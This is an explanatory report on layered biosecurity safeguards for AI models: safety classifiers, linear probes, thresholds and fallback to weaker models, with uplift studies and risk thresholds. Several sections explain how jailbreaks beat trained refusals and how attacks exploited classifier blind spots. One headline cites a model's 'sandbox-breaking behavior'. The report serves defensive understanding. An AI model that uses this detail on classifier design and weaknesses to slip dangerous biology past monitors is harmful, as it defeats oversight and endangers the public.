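# Biological safety classifiers and weaker fallback models as layered protection against AI help with dangerous pathogen research

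## What is the danger, and why use several layers of protection?

A biological safety classifier is an automated system that reads people's requests to an AI model and the model's replies, and blocks material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI, the US companies behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, both screen biology requests with these classifiers. When a classifier blocks a biology request to one of Anthropic's strongest public models, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which is called fallback.

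The arrangement dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic presented the current pair, which follows the same design, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and Claude Opus 5 answers them instead. Opus and Mythos are tiers of models, grouped by capability. Fable belongs to the Mythos tier, which is above Opus.

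### How a language model can help, and what uplift means

Large language models learn virology and genetic engineering, among many other subjects, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text that include scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. Scientists already use them to organise data, speed up analysis and choose which drug candidates to test. By August 2026, Anthropic rated Fable 5 as better than experts at some highly complex biological tasks.

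A person with bad intentions could find much of the same knowledge on the web, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a model could help them more. The web contains a lot of contradictory and misleading information, and a web page cannot help a reader whose procedure has just gone wrong. A good enough model can identify the reliable information, answer follow-up questions and look at the data. It may also supply some tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers learn by practice and rarely write down.

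Biology gets more attention than most other dangerous subjects because a virus can spread far beyond where someone releases it. Material obstacles have also shrunk, as synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to get. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) cautions that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

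A model adds to the danger if it gives a person help beyond what they could get from other sources. This help is called uplift. To measure it, Anthropic ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts then scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

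Anthropic concedes that a written plan is a long way from a weapon. In 2024 it tested whether Claude helped people do real laboratory work, using eight participants and basic protocols, and saw no uplift. But the participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many suppose. A trial with eight people and fairly easy tasks can't settle the matter either way, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger study.

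Uplift also varies in degree. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic had specialists grade uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 means specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide.

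The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. The planning trials used the internet as their baseline. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) instead measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. On that baseline, a model can count as dangerous even when a competitor's model already offers the same help. Measuring what one company's safeguards achieve today requires a comparison with everything now on the market, which is a harder test to pass.

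Nobody can say with confidence how likely such a catastrophe is. Anthropic considers it a low-probability, high-impact risk, admits that its staff disagree about the size of the risk, and wrote in the 2025 safeguards report that there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating it. There is at least some evidence that people try to use AI for biological harm. In a September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that it had disrupted since December 2025. In one case, the broadcaster WDBO reported, somebody asked Claude to support work on making a virus more harmful. With one exception, the misuse cases in all seven areas involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or the Mythos class. Fable had been public for only the last few months of that period, so the count is weak evidence about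 its safeguards, but it does show that people with harmful aims already use the lower-tier models.

### Why a vaccine and a weapon can begin with the same request

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could ask for help with either task in identical words.

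Capable adversaries know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic cites the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A classifier has only the text of the conversation and can't verify the user's laboratory or employer. For much of professional biology, that text doesn't contain the information needed to tell an honest request from a dishonest one.

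The two companies handle this differently. In June 2025 OpenAI said it trains its models to give the general public high-level insight into dual-use topics such as virology experiments and genetic engineering, but not the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Anthropic does not let its strongest public model help with any dual-use research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and has a weaker model answer instead. Under both approaches, legitimate researchers get less help than the best model could give.

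### Two kinds of user, two thresholds

The first kind of user who worries developers is someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to obtain and use a known agent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines a threshold for this case, which the company's system cards call CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help such people, alone or in groups, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a similar threshold, called "High" capability, for models that can meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training.

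Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The team seeks a new weapon whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. The obstacle is expertise, since perhaps only hundreds of specialists in the world could guide the work from the design of an agent through testing to its release. A model crosses CB-2 when it can replace one of these specialists, so that the team could complete all of this work without recruiting one. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

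These two users place different demands on a safeguard. In its 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need substantial and persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. A safeguard that occasionally fails can still stop such a person, because one good answer is not enough to get a beginner through a long project. The company acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a small amount of guidance. A team of trained biologists is closer to that kind of threat. Its members need less explained to them, and their questions will tend to look like ordinary professional research.

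This is why Anthropic now runs two kinds of classifier. A narrow classifier runs on all its recent frontier models and blocks help with biological or chemical weapons. A broad classifier runs only on the more capable models and also blocks help with dual-use research. Anthropic has not concluded that any of these models crosses CB-2. It judged that Mythos 5.1 does not, but still extended the restrictions to dual-use research because of the model's advanced abilities in the field.

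### The layers

For years the main protection was training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which proved easy to get around. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer what its safeguards forbid, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. As late as May 2025, Anthropic wrote that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were public and widely known for most AI models. A novice who needed months of help could look one up instead of having to devise one.

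Anthropic responded by stacking safeguards of different kinds, an approach known as defence in depth. Under an October 2024 plan recorded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), each layer should catch misuse that might get past the one before. The company first used a full set of these safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It did so as a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give people with basic scientific training serious help towards a weapon, though they had not shown that it could.

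Today's layers, roughly from the model outwards, are these:

1. Developers train the model itself to refuse requests for help with causing harm.
2. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI models, check the request and the answer in real time and block whatever falls into a forbidden category.
3. On Fable, the system passes a blocked biology request to a weaker model, at present Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's reasoning is that a model with less biological ability can give less assistance to a malicious user.
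4. Researchers who need more can apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer blocks. Anthropic's version for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program.
5. The company monitors use after the fact, with more powerful classifiers that would be too slow to run during a conversation. This requires stored conversations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos models.
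6. Security controls protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's classifiers or monitoring.
7. Outside the AI company, firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for and turn down dangerous sequences. OpenAI has called for stronger screening of this sort.

Layering safeguards helps less when they tend to miss the same requests. Suppose trained refusals miss one dangerous request in ten and a classifier also misses one in ten. If these failures were independent, one request in a hundred would get past both. The real share is likely to be higher, because wording that disguises a request's purpose may get past both the model and the classifier. Safeguards that check something other than the wording are less prone to this problem. For example, disguising a question doesn't help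 someone get an order past a DNA supplier that examines the sequence itself.

Layers can also fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for eleven months on 133 million conversations with contractors.

Every classifier misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, so low recall means that dangerous material gets through. A harmless request that it blocks is called a false positive. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical set of a million biology requests, ten of them harmful, a classifier with 99 per cent recall that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests would catch nearly all ten harmful requests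 but also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Broadening the classifier to catch more harmful requests would usually block more harmless ones too.

Fallback makes it less harmful for the classifier to flag a harmless question by mistake. A nursing student whose question is flagged gets an answer from Opus 5 instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can block a much wider range of questions than it otherwise would. It did so at the start, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It defended this choice by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers.

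Classifiers, fallback, vetting and monitoring work only if the company runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot impose any of these safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected that not every organisation would take the same precautions it did, and that capable biological AI might become widely accessible at the same time as tools for synthesising biological material. It therefore argued for defences that do not depend on any AI developer, such as DNA screening and earlier detection of new pathogens.

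## How does a biological safety classifier decide what to block?

A safety classifier reads a conversation and scores how likely it is to contain forbidden material. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. The developer has to decide what counts as forbidden and where to set the threshold.

Anthropic published its method in two papers, and the figures in both are the company's own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) set out the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less compute. Both papers deal with classifiers that block help with weapons, as the narrow classifier does. Anthropic later extended this work to build Fable's broad classifier.

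### From written rules to training examples

The process starts with a classifier constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. It is separate from Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In the 2025 paper's example, which concerns chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

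The allowed categories were essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifier blocks. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. With examples of both allowed and forbidden chemistry, it has to learn what separates a dangerous question from an ordinary one on the same subject.

Rules alone can't train a classifier, which needs a great many examples with the correct verdict attached. Anthropic uses language models to write them, in roughly this order:

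1. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that cover all the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests. Another model then removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Automated tools multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. The meaning stays the same, so the classifier learns to recognise forbidden content in many forms.
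4. A model invents new attacks, including some that run over many turns of conversation.
5. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers. For the 2025 paper, it collected these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model on this material, meaning it trains an existing model further for one particular job. In the 2025 tests, detection improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewording.

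This method lets the company respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples. The same procedure can correct a classifier that blocks too much. In summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's broad classifier to describe benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data.

However, invented requests may not resemble what scientists really ask. A model asked to write a harmless virology question will probably produce something tidier than a working virologist would type. Cunningham and colleagues list training data that better represents real traffic as one future improvement.

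### Checking the request, then the answer

The 2025 design used two classifiers. An input classifier read the user's request before the model replied, and an output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it. The output classifier updated its score with each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word), and the system stopped the answer as soon as the score crossed the threshold. Chatbots show their answers while still writing them, so a check that waited for the end would either delay every answer or come after the user had already seen it.

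This makes training harder. Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer, but the classifier must give a verdict when it has seen only the beginning. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict, from every partial answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. They used this formula for the prediction after token *t*:

prediction = (1 − ω) × (score at token *t*) + ω × (highest score so far)

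The weight ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token contributed to the learning, which kept it stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counted, which matches how the system works in use. A single mistakenly high score can cut off a good answer, and harmless text later in the answer can't undo that.

The system also has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

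To choose the thresholds, the researchers first set limits on false positives. They then tried different combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On single questions from the same collection, the false-positive rate could be at most 5 per cent.

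### What the first version achieved

The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It held up well against people paid to break it, but it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial chatbot. The researchers then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller, cheaper model.

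Researchers tested the improved version only on chemical weapons, measuring how well it protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against automated jailbreak attempts, including techniques absent from the classifiers' training. With only the model's trained refusals, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded. With the classifiers added, fewer than 5 per cent did. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Running them added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed for the model's answers.

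These are the best-known figures for the method, but they don't transfer directly to biology. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the classifiers blocked about 1.74 per cent of traffic, more than four times as much. An average over all users also understates the effect on some of them. Most people who use Claude never ask about chemistry, and according to the paper, the increase in false positives was more noticeable among those who do. The same is likely true for biologists.

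In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that the classifiers it deployed with Claude Opus 4 were smaller than the ones it had tested at large scale, and that it had aimed for fewer false positives. It warned that they might therefore be less robust than the tests suggested.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The output classifier in the first design never saw the user's request, even though the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this gap. They replaced the original pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then repeatedly checks the answer as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as before. But the new classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing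 power, because a larger model had to read every answer.

To reduce computation, the researchers ran two classifiers in sequence. The first, which needed less computing power, read everything and passed suspicious conversations, about 10 per cent of traffic, to a more accurate second classifier. Because the second could still let a conversation through, a false alarm from the first used only a little extra computation, so the researchers could make the first very sensitive without annoying users.

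The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have used three times less. The first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of the two-stage system's compute because it had to process every word of every conversation.

The next version replaced that first stage with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations to answer. In the paper's example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate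 classifier needs about 8 billion. However, developers have to train a new probe for each model they want to protect, because each model has its own activations.

The researchers needed two refinements to make the probe accurate enough. The first was to average its score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd word could not get a whole answer flagged. The second was to give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent for the shared opening. The new weighting let the probe rate the opening as harmless without penalty, while training still penalised it heavily for a high score in a harmless conversation.

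In the final system the probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the separate classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. When the researchers ran both on thousands of recorded attacks, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Layered protection needs this independence, which probably comes from the different evidence they use. The separate classifier reads the text, while the probe measures what happens inside the model that is answering.

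However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a disadvantage in biology. The second stage can correct some of these errors, but the probe still supplies more than half of the final score.

The paper compares four versions of the system:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
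| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.05 per cent figure, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. The paper compares it with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study, but the nearly eightfold difference is not a like-for-like comparison because the earlier study used different classifiers with a different constitution. Refusals fell by about a third from the older design in the table, though the final version refuses slightly more than the two before it. The final version's main improvement is that it uses roughly one-fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier needed. It also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses in testing.

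Anthropic began using the upgraded system in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

### OpenAI checks the topic first

OpenAI also screens biology in two stages, but its first stage has a simpler task than Anthropic's, which checks for harmful content and jailbreak attempts. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Only content on a high-risk subject goes on to a second check, which uses more compute.

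Recognising a topic is much easier than recognising a harmful purpose, so a small, fast model can reliably detect biology in the first stage. It doesn't matter if this stage flags a child's homework about cells, because the flag only sends the conversation to the second stage. The second stage, which takes more compute, must then separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology on its own. Nearly all of a professional biologist's conversations will go through it.

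OpenAI wrote in a June 2025 post that it uses the reasoning abilities of its advanced models to detect biological misuse. If a response looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed. They can suspend the account, and in extreme cases the company may notify the police. OpenAI did not include a recall figure for these monitors in the post.

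In a two-stage system, the second stage examines only the requests that the first stage flags, so the recall of each stage limits the recall of the whole system. If a hypothetical topic classifier recognises 95 per cent of harmful biology requests, and the second stage catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests it receives, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. Developers therefore make the first stage very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their early two-stage version so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets.

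### Where to draw the line

Anthropic has illustrated the placement of the boundary with a diagram of Fable 5's broad classifier. Biology requests run from left to right in order of increasing danger, and the diagram divides them into four zones:

- **Clearly benign:** ordinary questions, which the classifier should allow.
- **Safety margin:** questions that are very likely benign but close enough to the next zone that the classifier may block them as a precaution.
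- **Dual-use:** research that could serve a medical or a harmful purpose, which the classifier should block.
- **Harmful:** requests that are plainly dangerous, which it should also block.

The classifier blocks every request that falls beyond a set boundary. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the boundary was set so cautiously that the system blocked the entire safety margin around dangerous requests. Even very simple questions could be blocked. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model, though Fable answered the same question normally soon afterwards. The August update moved the boundary so that much of the margin was no longer blocked, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own tests.

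A safety margin is useful because the classifier's scores are imperfect. Some dual-use requests will score lower than they should and look almost benign. A blocking threshold set exactly at the edge of the dual-use zone would let those through. Lowering the threshold catches many of them, but it also blocks harmless questions with similar scores. Raising it reduces these false positives but misses more dual-use requests.

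In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) ran 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts through a biology filter at three levels of strictness. The loosest setting caught 13 of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 1 harmless one. The middle setting caught 18 and wrongly blocked 2, and the strictest caught 22 but wrongly blocked 13. The filter relied largely on keyword lists and the sample was tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained classifier would perform. But the pattern is typical, because the harmful requests that are hardest to catch look so much like ordinary biology that a filter strict enough to catch them also blocks many harmless requests.

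A developer can avoid this trade-off only by making the classifier better at telling the two groups apart. Anthropic says it did so in August 2026, and that it could move the line for blocking because the retrained classifier distinguishes benign from dual-use requests more accurately. If that is right, the update could remove many false positives without letting through many more dangerous requests.

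Whether this happened depends on how many dual-use and harmful requests now score below the new line. The diagram can't show this because it places every request in its correct zone, while a real classifier ranks some in the wrong order. Anthropic reported that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on such content, but the announcement gives no recall figure.

People at Anthropic decide which research belongs in the dual-use zone when they write the constitution, and the threshold doesn't affect that decision either. If they classed a branch of toxicology as benign, a perfectly accurate classifier would allow it, however dangerous it later proved to be.

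### The narrow classifier and the broad classifier

The narrow and broad classifiers differ mainly in what their constitutions forbid. On Anthropic's diagram, the narrow classifier's line between allowed and blocked content would lie near the edge of the harmful zone, with most dual-use research on the allowed side. The broad classifier's line lies to the left of the dual-use zone, which puts dual-use research on the blocked side.

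The company introduced the narrow classifier first, as part of its response to the CB-1 threat. A novice needs explicit help with a weapon, and a classifier has a fair chance of recognising such help.

In its June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer relying on the narrow classifier alone. It had become concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky biological research, and its models had improved at real scientific tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 connects this to CB-2, the threat of a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

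An expert team's questions can pass for ordinary research, so the broad classifier checks only whether a request belongs to a field of research that Anthropic has decided to restrict. This is easier than the narrow classifier's task because it doesn't require working out what the user intends. OpenAI's topic classifier is similar, but it sends biology requests for closer inspection, whereas Anthropic's broad classifier prevents Fable from answering.

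Since the August update, the broad classifier has allowed far more questions about health, clinical care and education, but it still blocks professional drug development and other dual-use research.

| | Narrow classifier | Broad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Help with biological or chemical weapons | Dual-use biology research as well |
| Runs on | All recent frontier Claude models | The more capable models, such as Fable |
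| Main concern | People with basic training and a known weapon (CB-1) | Expert teams and a new weapon (CB-2) |
| Effect on legitimate biologists | Blocks them only by mistake | Blocks much of their work by design |

The last row affects how to read Anthropic's statistics. The company counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's scope. Dual-use research is within the broad classifier's scope, so blocking an honest vaccine developer's question counts as a correct result. Anthropic could eliminate every false positive it counts and still keep Fable from doing most professional biology. The developer needs Anthropic to change the rules or grant an exemption, because a more accurate classifier would still block the question.

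## What happens to a blocked request, and which model answers it?

When Fable's broad classifier blocks a question in Anthropic's own apps, the question automatically goes to a weaker model. Other companies that build Claude into their software through the API (an interface for programmers) have to set up this handover themselves.

### A flagged request in the Claude app

Fable's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, Claude's memory and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block. For example, if someone asks Fable only to tidy up a spreadsheet, the classifier could flag virology data inside it. But a classifier that checked only the typed message would miss a dangerous question in an attached document.

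If a classifier flags the request, this is what happens by default:

1. Fable stops, either before it has written anything or partway through its answer.
2. The app runs the same request again on an Opus model, in the same conversation.
3. A notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus from then on, unless the user selects Fable again.

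The last step is more a convenience than a security measure, because the user can go back to Fable at any time. But the flagged text stays in the conversation, so Fable's classifier may well block the next message too. A user who stays on Opus also gets the weaker model's answers to later questions unrelated to biology.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a block pauses the conversation, and they can revise the message or send it to a weaker model. This works the same way on the web, on phones and in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

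The notice and the label are useful to scientists, who need to know which model produced a result. An attacker can also use them to see that an attempt has failed. Anthropic discourages repeated attempts by charging for a blocked biology request even if Fable hasn't written anything, so anyone who tries thousands of wordings pays for each one. It doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that its classifiers block before Fable writes anything.

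Anthropic says its classifiers had some of their lowest false-positive rates in biology as of September 2026. But it doesn't count blocks on dual-use research as false positives, so a vaccine researcher who pays by usage can pay for a block that Anthropic considers correct, then pay again for the answer from Opus.

### Through the API, a refusal comes first

A programmer who sends the same question through the API gets no answer from a fallback model by default. The system returns a refusal that names the policy area responsible, which is "bio" for biology. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that the refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error. Software that watches only for errors would miss it, and its user might see an empty reply.

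Programmers can set up a fallback in advance. The simplest way is to let Anthropic choose the model, which it does separately for each policy area. Programmers can also list up to three models, in order of preference, from those Anthropic permits as fallbacks. At Fable 5's launch, the API's automatic fallback went only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

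Even then, the fallback doesn't always run. If the weaker model is overloaded, the programmer gets the original refusal. Automatic fallback also isn't available for large batches of requests, so a laboratory that submits thousands of questions at once has to collect the refused ones and resend them.

The system falls back to Opus only when a classifier blocks a request, not when Fable declines one because of its own training. The API reports both events as refusals.

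The weaker model, Opus 5, receives the earlier conversation, including any answers Fable has already given. It does not receive the internal reasoning Fable wrote before those answers, because Opus 5 can't read it and the API removes it.

When a block interrupts Fable's answer, the weaker model either continues it or starts over, depending on how the software displays text. If the software shows text as the model writes it, the user has already seen the opening of Fable's answer. The weaker model receives that opening and continues from there, and a marker in the response shows where it takes over. If the software waits for the complete answer, the system leaves out Fable's unfinished text and the weaker model answers from the beginning.

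As in the app, later messages tend to stay with the weaker model. For about an hour, the API sends further messages in that conversation directly to the model that took over, provided the programmer still has fallback switched on. This avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would predictably block again. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a kind of digital fingerprint of it, not the text itself. The company doesn't guarantee that this will work every time, so Fable may still receive a later message.

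### Fable and Mythos are one model, and Opus is another

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they have learned the same biology and differ only in their safeguards. At the June launch, Anthropic offered cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Different Mythos customers can therefore have different permissions.

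Falling back to Opus adds security because Opus is a separate, less capable model. Fable has the full biological ability of Mythos, and the classifiers are meant to keep people from using it. If the classifiers miss a request, the sender may get an answer from Anthropic's strongest model. Opus has less of that ability, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge or skill that a model doesn't have.

In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. The company's early data also showed no fallback in more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions, so most users effectively had Mythos 5. That figure covers sessions on all subjects, not only biology.

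Accounts differ on how much the weaker model could do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable hands over. In its August update, Anthropic claimed only that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable could. Anthropic's wording is the safer guide to what fallback is supposed to achieve, because it allows that the weaker model might still give some help.

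### Which model answers, and since when

The weaker model has changed once since Fable's launch. The table lists the biology routes up to November 2026.

| Date | Model the user chose | Model that takes over a blocked biology request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | None, because Opus 5 has no biology fallback |
| July or early August 2026 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
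| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and later restored them. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributed the interruption to government directives.

Opus 5 came out in July, and by 7 August Anthropic was naming it as the model that answered blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to September. Fable 5.2 kept the same fallback but used it less. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1.

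Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in this field than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the model as better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 of long, realistic research projects that lead to new discoveries. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. A virologist who chooses Opus 5 from the start gets the model that would have taken over from Fable, without the interruption.

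Opus 5.5 is an exception to this pattern. It improved enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, and it now passes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. It still answers everyday questions about health and education. Because two models in the Opus tier follow different rules, a model's name doesn't reliably indicate which biology requests it will answer.

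This also changed how Anthropic chooses the fallback model. The June system card said that blocked requests in the apps went to the most recent Opus model. Fable 5.2 passes biology requests to Opus 5 rather than the newer Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 is itself too capable to answer them without restrictions.

If each new Opus model is better at biology than the last, Anthropic will have to keep an older one in service or build a new one that is deliberately weaker at it. Anthropic could also decide that a stronger model is safe enough to answer, but this would weaken the original reason for the fallback.

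Anthropic chooses the fallback model for cybersecurity separately. Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 passes some of its own to the same model. A model can therefore be weak enough to answer one kind of sensitive request but too strong to answer another.

The routes could change again without much notice. Anthropic's list of models does not include the API's default route for each model, and Anthropic tells programmers to check which model answered each request. Its documentation also lists classifiers on two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so they can return refusals, as Fable and Opus can. Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback in the API, so programmers have to arrange their own.

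### A second block on the weaker model

A request that reaches Opus 5 may still go unanswered, because Opus 5 has its own safety systems, including the narrow classifier. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers since the Claude 4 generation have been able to stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

Three requests to Fable show how the two classifiers work together. A student who asks how vaccines train the immune system should get an answer from Fable, because the question falls outside both classifiers' scope. A drug company's question about virology research will probably trigger the broad classifier, but the narrow classifier should let it through, so Opus 5 answers it. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, the broad classifier should stop the request on Fable, and the narrow one should stop it again on Opus 5.

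If Opus 5 also blocks a biology request, Anthropic's apps don't try an even weaker model, although the user can revise the message. For programmers who have listed several fallback models, the request may go to the next model on the list, but each of those models can also decline. If they all do, the programmer receives the last model's refusal.

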